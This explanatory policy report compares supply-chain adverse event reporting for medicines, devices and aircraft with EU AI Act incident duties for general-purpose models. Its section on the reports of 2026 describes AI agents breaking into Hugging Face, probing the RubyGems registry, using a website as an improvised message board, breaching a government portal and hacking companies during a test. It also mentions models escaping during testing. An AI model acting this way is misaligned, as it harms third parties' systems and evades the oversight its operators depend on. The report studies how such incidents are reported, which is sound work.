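# Adverse event reporting through supply chains in medicines, medical devices and aviation, and what it offers general-purpose AI

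## Why do makers depend on others to learn that their products have failed?

Adverse event reporting is the practice of telling a product's maker, or a public authority, that the product may have harmed someone. Medicines, medical devices and aircraft each have a reporting system, and European Union law sets out who must report, to whom and how fast. These systems exist because makers (the companies legally answerable for a product) are seldom present when it fails. A drug company sells to wholesalers and hospitals and does not meet the patient. An aircraft manufacturer delivers its aircraft to an airline, whose pilots and mechanics then see what goes wrong. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models are in a similar position, because many people use those models through products that someone else sells.

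### The heparin outbreak of 2007–08

An American case shows how slowly reports of harm can travel. Heparin is a drug that stops blood from clotting, and clinics inject it during most dialysis sessions. From 19 November 2007, children on dialysis at a hospital in Missouri began to have allergic-type reactions within minutes of starting treatment, with swollen faces, racing hearts and falling blood pressure. By 10 December, clinics had told a dialysis supply company about similar reactions. Another supply company gathered about 50 reports from six states in the two weeks or so around the new year. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did not learn of the reactions until 7 January, seven weeks after the first one, when Missouri's health department passed on a report from the hospital. Baxter Healthcare, the maker of the heparin, recalled nine lots on 17 January. These dates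 come from CDC's *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (2008), written while the investigation was still under way.

Baxter had some warning before the recall. In an advisory, the US drug regulator counted nearly 350 reports to Baxter and to the agency itself since late December (FDA, 2008). But the warning did not come until about five weeks after the first children fell ill, and a couple of weeks after one of the supply companies knew.

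No one suspected heparin at first. FDA began by contacting the manufacturer of a medical device, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review by the US Congress's auditors. This was sensible because investigators had blamed earlier clusters of this kind on the filters in dialysis machines, or on the gas that sterilises them. Pooling the cases revealed a pattern that a single clinic with two or three sick patients could not have seen. Of the first 65 cases that CDC confirmed or judged probable, 61 involved Baxter's heparin. The filters came from four companies, and the most common make was involved in only 26 cases.

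Baxter had not made the active ingredient. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, the supply chain starts in Chinese slaughterhouses. Small workshops extract crude heparin from pig intestines, consolidators sometimes buy and resell it, and a plant then refines it. FDA learned on 23 January that Baxter's ingredient came from Scientific Protein Laboratories, a supplier with plants in Wisconsin and China. It took until 17 March to identify the contaminant. GAO reports that the supplier's later tests found the contaminant in material dating back to 2006, but FDA never found out who had put it there. Investigators eventually counted 152 reactions in 113 patients across 13 states, according to NEJM Clinician.

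### From harm to remedy

After a product causes harm, somebody has to notice the harm, suspect the product and report it, and the report has to reach a party able to fix the cause. Cases can be lost at each of these four steps, and the losses compound. As an illustration, if half of all cases got through each step, one in sixteen would reach that party. Under-reporting is a known weakness of all these systems. A warning then has to travel back down the supply chain. One patient, for example, reacted on 21 January to heparin from a lot that Baxter had recalled four days earlier.

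The problem with heparin was easy to notice because patients reacted about five minutes after the injection. Failures in AI products are often harder to notice. Conventional software tends to fail with an error message that points to the broken part, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes AI products that go wrong without an error. For example, a supplier may tighten a safety filter, which then blocks good answers while every dashboard still looks healthy. Automated monitoring is only a partial solution. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

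The parties differ by industry but fill comparable roles. In the table, a model provider is the company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the market. A downstream provider builds an AI system on someone else's model, and a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Intermediaries are the parties between the maker and the person harmed.

| Product | Maker | Supplier of a component | Intermediaries | User | Authority in the EU |
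|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Marketing authorisation holder, the company licensed to sell it | Producer of the active ingredient | Wholesalers, pharmacists, doctors, hospitals | Patient | European Medicines Agency and national agencies |
| Medical device | Manufacturer | Producers of batteries, sensors or software | Importers, distributors, hospitals | Clinician or patient | National device authorities |
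| Aircraft | Design approval holder, the company holding the certificate for the design | Producers of engines and parts | Airlines, repair shops | Crew and passengers | European Union Aviation Safety Agency and national authorities |
| AI product | Downstream provider for the product, model provider for the model | Model provider | Cloud resellers, deployers | Employee or consumer | AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most products |

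The AI row is the newest and least settled. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI row is also the only one in which one company appears in two columns.

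### How a general-purpose model reaches people

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task and go into many different products. A provider that sells its own finished chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, deals with users directly. But models also reach users in other ways, and the provider can see less of how they are used in some cases than in others.

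Downstream providers most commonly use a general-purpose AI model through a programming interface, or API. Their software sends text to the model provider's servers and gets the model's answer back. The model provider may be able to inspect this traffic, depending on its privacy terms, but it does not see what the person did with the answer. Sometimes a cloud company resells the access, and the model provider may not know who the final customer is. A downstream provider may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on its own examples, and the result can behave differently from the version the model provider tested. Some providers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can download these and run the model on their own machines, without any traffic going back to the provider.

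Children's toys show how the maker of an AI model can depend on outsiders to report failures. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG found that Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, would explain how to find and light matches and would talk at length about sex. OpenAI, whose model was in the bear, suspended FoloToy after PIRG's report, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). PIRG had found the problem by buying the toy and talking to it, although the bear's conversations presumably passed through OpenAI's own servers.

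PIRG tested a toy rabbit from the Chinese company Alilo, advertised as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and it too strayed into sexual topics. OpenAI had no direct relationship with Alilo and saw no API activity from the company's domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Alilo may have got access through a reseller, used an account in another name, or advertised the toy falsely. Futurism's *Model Behavior* later found FoloToy still claiming to offer OpenAI models, while OpenAI maintained that the company's access remained revoked. FoloToy might have opened a new account or switched to one of OpenAI's downloadable models. PIRG also found at least five toys advertised online as using Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to put its AI in products for minors.

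So a model provider can receive a perfectly good report about a named toy and still be unsure whether its model is inside.

### Finished product or part?

OpenAI could be seen as either the maker of a faulty product or the supplier of a part in these cases, and safety law treats the two differently. In broad terms, the maker of a finished product has to collect reports of harm, investigate them and answer to the authority. A supplier answers mainly to its customer, and it learns of a failure if the customer chooses to mention it or has agreed to by contract. Baxter was the maker and Scientific Protein Laboratories the supplier. The distinction is less clear in aviation, because the company that designs an engine can hold a certificate for that engine and have a maker's duties for it.

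There is a decent argument for treating the model as a part, because the downstream provider decides who the product is for, what instructions the model gets and which safeguards surround it. Futurism's *Toys With Emotions* reports that FoloToy had used its own filters in place of OpenAI's. OpenAI told the press that it had suspended the toymaker for breaking its policies. On that view, the toymaker made the faulty product. US senators were less forgiving of OpenAI in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They noted that OpenAI itself says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, and questioned why the company had then agreed to work with the toy company Mattel.

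A better reason than blame for bringing reports to the model provider is that a fault in the model may well be in every other product that uses it, and the downstream provider cannot repair it. Contaminated heparin caused a similar problem because the drug is also an ingredient or coating in many medical devices. GAO counted 15 companies besides Baxter that together withdrew at least 72 device products and 11 medicines, and none of them could have removed the contamination at its source.

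Unlike an ingredient supplier, which cannot alter a batch after shipping it, an AI provider that runs its model on its own servers can change the model for every customer at once. This makes a late report more harmful, since the provider could have fixed the problem quickly. The provider cannot change copies of the weights that others have downloaded.

Working out whether the model is at fault is itself hard. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes an invented but believable hospital in which one company's software transcribes doctors' dictation and another company's model uses those records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Biased transcription shifts the data and makes the sepsis model worse, and the transcription company may not know that it contributed. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises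 a closed discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, adds that confidentiality clauses typically keep each company from seeing the others' data. These are views from people in the field, not measurements, but they fit the toy cases.

Incident records suggest that people rarely link an incident to the underlying model. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the companies that had provided or deployed the system involved, to compare them with the risks those companies disclose. Also counting companies that provided components, such as the model inside another company's system, added only 53. Components may seldom be to blame, but it seems at least as likely that public accounts of these incidents often don't name the model. The count can't distinguish between these explanations.

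### Terms, and three mechanisms to test

Writers on AI failures disagree about what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so, which is broad enough for a comparison across industries. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. A hazard is a condition of the system itself. Kumma would explain how to use matches, which was a hazard. If a child followed the explanation and a parent stepped in in time, that would be a near miss, and if the child was burned, it would be a harm event.

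A serious incident is an event that somebody must report because its harm exceeds a legal threshold. Each law sets its own threshold. The EU's AI Act has one, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act may not cover some future cases. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Act's definition rests mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

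The older industries offer three mechanisms that might carry news of AI failures to the companies able to act on it. One is the relay duty, which legally requires an intermediary or authority to pass a failure report on to the maker. AI law has little of this so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every reporting duty it examined requires a single company or public body to report on what it controls itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists clear handoffs between model developers, platforms and deployers as work to be done. A relay duty also depends on somebody suspecting the right product. If the dialysis supply company had been under such a duty on 10 December, its report might well have gone to a filter manufacturer.

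Shared databases address that weakness by pooling reports from parties who each have only part of the information. For example, Wei and Heim cite a study of the US aviation regulator's records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that others had also submitted.

The remaining mechanism is traceability, the ability to identify which component was in a failed product and which other products contain it. Lot numbers let Baxter recall nine lots, all from one plant, within days of the first national alert. Tracing failed further up the supply chain, where consolidators had mixed batches from many workshops and two of them refused to give FDA's inspectors full access in China.

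## What must be reported in the EU today when a general-purpose model is involved in harm?

Suppose a user in the EU dies after eating a poisonous mushroom that a cooking app identified as safe. The app's seller built it on another company's model. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act requires only the model provider to report the death, and only if the model is one of the most capable on the market. The seller will probably hear of the death first, but the Act does not require it to tell the model provider or anyone else. Stricter rules for sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment, start in December 2027, but even then a company that builds on another company's model will not have to inform that model's provider.

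### What model providers must report

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the legal label for the most capable ones, to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of less capable general-purpose models have no such duty. Reports go "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty began on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

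The Act does not set a deadline in days for these reports. It is also unclear what counts as a serious incident for a model, because the Act defines the term only for AI systems, meaning finished applications. Under that definition, a serious incident is a failure of the system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

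Most of the missing detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the groups that drafted its safety chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, and lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. A company that has not signed still has the duty under Article 55 if its model has systemic risk, but it must show that it complies in another way, and the Code's deadlines do not bind it.

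Commitment 9 of the Code deals with serious incidents. For each one, the provider has to record and report nine things, as far as it knows them:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model was involved
5. what material exists on the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
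8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed
9. related patterns from the provider's own monitoring, such as data on near misses

The initial report covers items 1 to 7. Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report with all nine items within 60 days of the resolution, and it keeps the records for at least five years. The Commission has published a template for reports on these models, and according to act legal, submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

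The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm. The table compares the Code's deadlines with those in Article 73, the Act's rule for high-risk AI systems. The Article 73 deadlines closely resemble those for medical devices.

| Harm | Model provider, under the Code | Provider of a high-risk system, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
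| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread across member states |
| The clock starts when | The provider learns that its model was involved | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident |

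When the reporting period starts matters more than how many days it lasts. Suppose the mushroom death happens on 1 March and the family tells the app's seller on 3 March. The model provider comes across a news story in June, and on 20 June it learns that the app runs on its model. Its initial report is due on 30 June, four months after the death. The rule could hardly work otherwise, since a company cannot report what it does not know. But this means the deadlines do not ensure that the AI Office will hear of a downstream failure quickly.

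Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release. It lists eleven example methods, including collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying outsiders who find flaws, watching public forums and keeping privacy-preserving logs. Signatories must take the list into account but can choose among the methods. A signatory that sells or uses a system containing its own model must monitor the model there. The Code has no equivalent requirement for products that other companies build.

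Measure 9.1 adds that signatories should review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for downstream providers, users and others to report incidents, by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". A signatory without a channel arguably has nothing to tell them, and downstream providers that know about a channel don't have to use it.

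Samwald and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty in the Code's preamble, where they observe that the relevant information is often scattered and that some of it may be gone by the time the provider hears of an incident. For a downstream product, the downstream provider may hold all of the instructions to the model, the user's history and the safeguards around the model. A root cause analysis without them may make little progress.

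### High-risk systems: a fuller duty that has not started

High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, and some AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Under Article 73, the system's provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) in the country where it happened. The provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

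The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts a failure as a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, even when a person made the final decision. A recruitment system would meet this test if it discarded qualified applicants because of their ethnicity before a human recruiter saw the rest. The draft excludes harm from unexpected uses of a system and would limit reports on fundamental rights to significant, large-scale interference.

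After reporting, the provider must investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This could be difficult for a downstream provider that uses a model hosted on someone else's servers, because the model provider can update or retire the model and has no reason to delay if it has not heard of the incident.

Article 26(5) also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the system's provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties. This is a relay duty like those in the older industries, but it extends up the supply chain only as far as the system's provider.

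Several industries fall partly or wholly outside these rules. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights law, because device law covers other harm. The draft guidance applies the same limit to much critical infrastructure and to banks, which already report under other laws. One of these is the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, which requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. AI built into cars and aircraft is outside Article 73. So reports about failures of a single model could go to a device authority, a financial supervisor and a cybersecurity agency, and Article 73 does not require any of these bodies to contact the model provider.

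None of this operates in practice yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the same December 2027 date for Article 27, a deployer's duty that directly follows Article 26 in the Act. A widely used online copy of Article 73 still shows the old start date of 2 August 2026.

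Article 73 is in a different chapter from the deployer's duties, so a lawyer might argue that it has formally applied since August. That would probably change little, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed.

The guidance is also late, since the Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) dates the draft to 26 September, with comments open until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected at the time that the final version would apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's page still offered only drafts of the guidance and of the template for high-risk systems, and no final version appears to have followed. The draft is unfinished. Several of its lists end in a bracketed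 ellipsis, and a sentence on when to involve outside assessors stops after the word "if". The 24-hour reading could therefore still change.

### Who has to tell the model provider?

If the system works as it should in 2028, an employer that finds its recruitment software has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity will inform the software company within 24 hours, and that company will report to the national authority within 15 days. The authority will immediately notify the Commission, as Article 73 requires. The Commission's AI Office supervises the provider of the model inside the software, but nobody has to tell the model's provider about the problem, even though the bias may come from the model and affect other recruiters' software too. The Commission could choose to pass the report on. The draft guidance's entry on the Commission's role is a single line about an alert system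 for other market authorities.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, including suppliers of general-purpose models, even free and open-source ones. The agreement has to cover the information, technical access and help that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act, so information flows from the model provider to its customer. The two companies may add a clause about the customer reporting failures to the model provider, but the Act doesn't require one. Article 53(1)(b) likewise requires model providers to supply documentation to companies building on their models.

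The model provider might still learn of a serious incident if the downstream provider asks it for help with the required investigation. The agreement under Article 25(4) would give the downstream provider grounds to ask, and it would presumably have to explain what went wrong. This seems most likely when the downstream provider already suspects the model. Downstream providers can also complain to the AI Office about a model provider, but they are not required to, and such complaints concern breaches of the Act, not incidents as such.

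A deployer's report reaches the model provider when one company supplies both the model and the high-risk system. This may happen less often than one would expect, because under Article 25(1)(c) a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can legally become that system's provider. An employer that used an ordinary chatbot to screen applicants could then have to report to the authority but not to the chatbot's maker.

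The table covers only the AI Act. Data protection, cybersecurity and product safety laws may require some of these parties to notify an authority.

| Party | Must report a serious incident to | Must tell a separate model provider? | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not applicable | Since August 2025 |
| Provider of any other general-purpose model | Nobody | Not applicable | No duty |
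| Provider of a high-risk system | National authority | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | System's provider, importer or distributor, and authorities | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system | Nobody | No | No duty |
| Cloud company reselling access to a model | Nobody | No | No duty |
| Consumer | Nobody | No | No duty |

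Ordinary chatbots, writing assistants and coding tools mostly belong in the row for other AI systems. Kumma, the talking bear that explained how to light matches, may well belong there too. The EU's toy safety law is one of the product laws that can make an AI system high-risk, but only under narrow conditions that a conversational feature may not meet. If a child in the EU had followed the bear's advice and been hospitalised with burns, FoloToy might have had nothing to report under the Act. Assuming that the bear's model has systemic risk, OpenAI would have had to report under the Code within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The consumer group that discovered the fault would have had no duty to tell anyone.

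### The reports and non-reports of 2026

The most prominent test of this duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also reported the break-in to the AI Office.

OpenAI did not report every case. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*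 (2026). OpenAI also had not reported another case, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv inferred that the company might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, but if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, it might not have had to report that incident even under a broad reading.

Lawyers and analysts disagree even about whether the Hugging Face break-in must be reported. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious damage to property, so the Act's definition arguably does not cover it. Herbosch considers it reportable. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. The Code is the clearest, since it names cyberattacks and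 gives signatories five days to report them. OpenAI has signed the Code, which makes a narrow reading of the Act's definition harder for the company to defend, although the Code is voluntary. In California, officials concluded that the same break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026).

The Act also exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers models that escape during testing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Code has signatories track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release.

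Neither dispute would matter much for the mushroom death, because death is in the Act's definition and the model would already be on the market. But the model provider may never hear of the death. The incidents of 2026 don't show whether providers learn of such cases, because they involved the providers' own agents. OpenAI did not need a customer to tell it what its agents had done at Hugging Face. The closest to a downstream case may be Google's, whose Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked. That delay doesn't show how quickly the laboratory informed Google.

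Companies can be slow to report incidents even when they have first-hand access to the facts. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Under the Code, a comparable breach in the EU would call for an initial report within five days, with the root cause analysis to follow.

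Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also described the October step as an investigation. But Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

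In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk's summary of the questions includes none about how either company learns of failures in its customers' products.

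## How does a drug company hear of a side effect?

A company licensed to sell a medicine in the EU, the marketing authorisation holder, can hear of a side effect from a patient, a doctor, a pharmacist, a national authority or a medical journal. It has to record every suspected case it learns of and report most of them. Patients never have to report side effects, and doctors and pharmacists have to only where national law requires it, so the system relies largely on people choosing to report the harm they notice. The rules are much stricter for the company's contracted partners. If a distributor under contract learns of a side effect, EU guidance treats the company as knowing too, and the reporting deadline is counted from then.

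The basic duties are in Title IX of Directive 2001/83/EC. Regulation 726/2004 extends them to medicines that the Commission licenses for the whole EU, and provides for EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. Implementing Regulation 520/2012 sets out the details. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adds guidance called good pharmacovigilance practices (pharmacovigilance means monitoring a medicine's safety), and Module VI covers collecting and submitting reports. The guidance is not law, but inspectors use it to judge companies.

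### Who has to report, and who may

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman in Lyon starts taking a new tablet for joint pain. An Irish company holds the licence, and a French distributor sells the tablet under contract. On 2 March 2026 a hospital admits her with jaundice, a sign of liver trouble.

The leaflet in a medicine's packet asks the patient to tell a doctor or pharmacist about any side effect, or to report it to the national authority herself. She can also phone the company, which may not refuse to consider a report just because it comes from a patient. A doctor does not have to confirm the report, but the company should ask her permission to contact one.

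The directive requires member states only to encourage doctors and pharmacists to report side effects, but lets them make reporting mandatory. In France, doctors, dentists, midwives and pharmacists must immediately report any suspected side effect to a regional public centre, not to the company.

A wholesaler that suspects a medicine is falsified must immediately inform the authority and, where applicable, the licence holder. EU guidelines on distribution add that wholesalers should pass on complaints about possible quality defects without delay. There is no similar rule for side effects, perhaps because wholesalers can spot a suspicious packet but don't deal with patients.

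Medical journals are another route, since doctors sometimes publish unusual cases. Module VI calls for companies to search the literature at least once a week. EMA screens selected journals for several hundred common active ingredients, and companies don't have to report the cases in those journals again. Otherwise, every seller of an old painkiller might report the same article. Companies still have to check the journals EMA doesn't cover.

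| Who learns of the side effect | Must they report it? | Where the report goes |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | No | National authority, a health professional or the company |
| Doctor or pharmacist | Only if national law requires it | Usually the national authority or a regional centre |
| Wholesaler with no safety role | No | Not applicable |
| Company's contracted partner | Yes, under its contract | The company |
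| National authority | Yes | EudraVigilance |
| Marketing authorisation holder | Yes | EudraVigilance |

### What makes a report valid

A report needs four elements before anyone has to submit it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), which amends the 2012 regulation, makes them the minimum in all cases:

- **An identifiable reporter.** A name, initials, an address or a profession can be enough.
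- **An identifiable patient.** The company doesn't need her name. Her age, sex or initials will do, but "a patient" on its own will not.
- **At least one suspected adverse reaction.** Jaundice qualifies, while an unspecified "side effect" does not.
- **The medicine concerned.**

If an element is missing, the company must keep the report and try to get the missing information rather than wait for the reporter to call back.

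The deadline then depends on whether the reaction was serious. A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, puts the patient in hospital or prolongs a stay there, leaves a lasting or significant disability, or causes a birth defect. Module VI also counts other medically important events as serious. Companies have 15 days to report serious reactions from anywhere in the world, and 90 days to report non-serious reactions that happen in the EU. The woman in Lyon is in hospital, so the company has 15 days to report her reaction.

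None of this requires proof that the tablet caused the jaundice. Livers fail for many reasons, and a doctor with one patient usually can't tell which one applies. If doctors waited to report until they were sure, nobody would collect the cases that together might point to the cause, as the heparin cases did.

Module VI treats a volunteered report as a suspected side effect even if the reporter gives no opinion on the cause. The company's doctors can record their disagreement in the report, but they can't drop the case on that ground alone. They can drop it if the reporter has explicitly ruled out the medicine and the company agrees. Because the bar is so low, many reports describe coincidences, and a single report is weak evidence that a drug did anything.

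A stricter test applies when the company sought the information. Many companies pay for patient support programmes, in which nurses phone patients to ask how treatment is going and hear about many symptoms, such as headaches. A report from such a programme counts as a suspected reaction only if the reporter or the company thinks the medicine may have been the cause.

Volunteered and solicited reports have become harder to tell apart as companies gather more data online. A revised international guideline, E2D(R1), is meant to clarify the distinction. It took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, according to EMA's *ICH E2D post-approval safety data management*, which also describes new codes for labelling reports from support programmes, market research and digital platforms. EudraVigilance will adopt the codes later. According to the newsletter RegIntelHub, companies have until 18 September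 to adapt, and EMA is expected to revise Module VI to match.

### When the deadline starts

Module VI calls the start of the reporting period day zero. For a company, this is the day the four elements reach any of its personnel, "including medical representatives and contractors". A casual remark to a sales representative is enough if it contains all four elements, even if the representative doesn't recognise it as a safety report and the safety department hasn't heard about it. The company must report by day 15, counting weekends.

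The medicines rule differs from the EU's Code of Practice for AI models, under which the deadline runs from when the model provider learns that its model was involved. A drug company gains no extra time if its partner is slow to pass on reports of side effects, and it gains nothing by organising its business so that those reports stay with the partner.

Companies should regularly screen the websites and social media pages they own, pay for or control, but they don't have to search the rest of the internet. If the woman's daughter writes about the jaundice on the company's own page, the reporting deadline is counted from the day she posts, even if nobody at the company has read the comment, so the company should screen the page often enough to meet it. If she writes on an independent patients' forum, the company has to act only once it becomes aware of the post.

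For journal articles, the deadline starts when the company becomes aware of a publication containing the four elements. If it has hired another firm to search the literature, the deadline starts when that firm becomes aware of the publication. Articles often name only the active ingredient, which several companies may sell. A company can rule out its own product if, for instance, the patient had an injection and the company sells only tablets. Otherwise, it should treat the case as its own.

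If the company learns something important about an existing serious case, such as a test result or another drug the patient was taking, it has 15 days from then to send an update.

Weaker ties to the company are harder to classify. A wholesaler that only buys and resells the tablet has some kind of contract, but it doesn't work on the company's behalf as a distributor or call centre does. Pharmacists who dispense the tablet have even weaker ties, and what they know doesn't count as the company's knowledge until they tell someone who works for it.

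Treating the company as aware doesn't guarantee that anyone there looks at the information. In June 2012 EMA disclosed that British inspectors had found about 80,000 reports at Roche, a Swiss drug company, from a patient support programme it sponsored in the United States. The reports had built up over years, and Roche had not assessed whether they described suspected side effects, although the rules already made it responsible for them. They included 15,161 deaths, though many of these patients were seriously ill and may have died of their disease. A later EMA review found that the backlog did not change the balance of benefits and risks for the medicines involved.

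### Agreements with partners

Since partners' delays count against the company, it needs them to forward reports quickly. Companies arrange this in safety data exchange agreements, also known as pharmacovigilance agreements. A typical agreement sets out who collects reports, how soon the partner must forward them, who submits them to EudraVigilance and who searches the journals. The partner might have one working day to pass on a serious case. The two companies may also compare their lists of reports every month to check that none went missing.

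EMA's guidance calls for a drug company to have a pharmacovigilance agreement with any partner that directly or indirectly affects the company's safety monitoring, according to *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023), a position paper from Medicines for Europe, the trade association for makers of generic drugs. That can include a distributor with no formal safety role, because patients and pharmacists may well complain to it.

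EU law used to leave most of the content to the parties. Since 12 February 2026, a company that hands safety tasks to another firm has had to include certain terms in the contract. According to the European Commission, these must cover:

- the partner's role and responsibilities
- its obligation to exchange safety data with the company and, where relevant, the method
- arrangements for audits and inspections
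- its consent to audits by the company and inspections by the authorities

The partner needs the company's written consent to pass a safety task to another firm, and its contract with that firm must include the same terms. The company must audit the partner even if an older contract doesn't mention audits, so a call centre can't refuse one on those grounds. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that EMA has since updated its guideline on inspections to reflect the new rules.

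The Commission did not set a number of days for the partner to forward a report. It had little need to, because the company has a deadline and will want to keep as much of that time as possible for its assessment. The company also remains legally responsible for everything it delegates, as EMA's *Pre-authorisation guidance* emphasises. If the French distributor breaks its contract by forgetting to forward a report, the Irish company is still responsible for missing the legal deadline. For centrally licensed medicines, the Commission can fine a licence holder up to 5% of its annual EU turnover.

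This arrangement suits an industry in which the company chooses its partners and can drop them. It works less well for people who have no contract with the company, such as hospital doctors.

### The Lyon case, with dates

Suppose the distributor's contract gives it one working day to forward serious cases. The hospital pharmacist happens to know the distributor's sales representative.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Effect on the deadline |
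|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The hospital admits the woman | None, because nobody working for the company knows |
| 6 March | The pharmacist tells the representative that a patient on the tablet has jaundice | None yet, because nothing identifies the patient. The distributor should ask for more |
| 9 March | The pharmacist emails that the patient is a woman of 58 | Day zero |
| 10 March | The distributor forwards the report to the company | Day 1 |
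| 20 March | The company submits the report to EudraVigilance | Day 11 |
| 24 March | | Day 15, the last permitted day |
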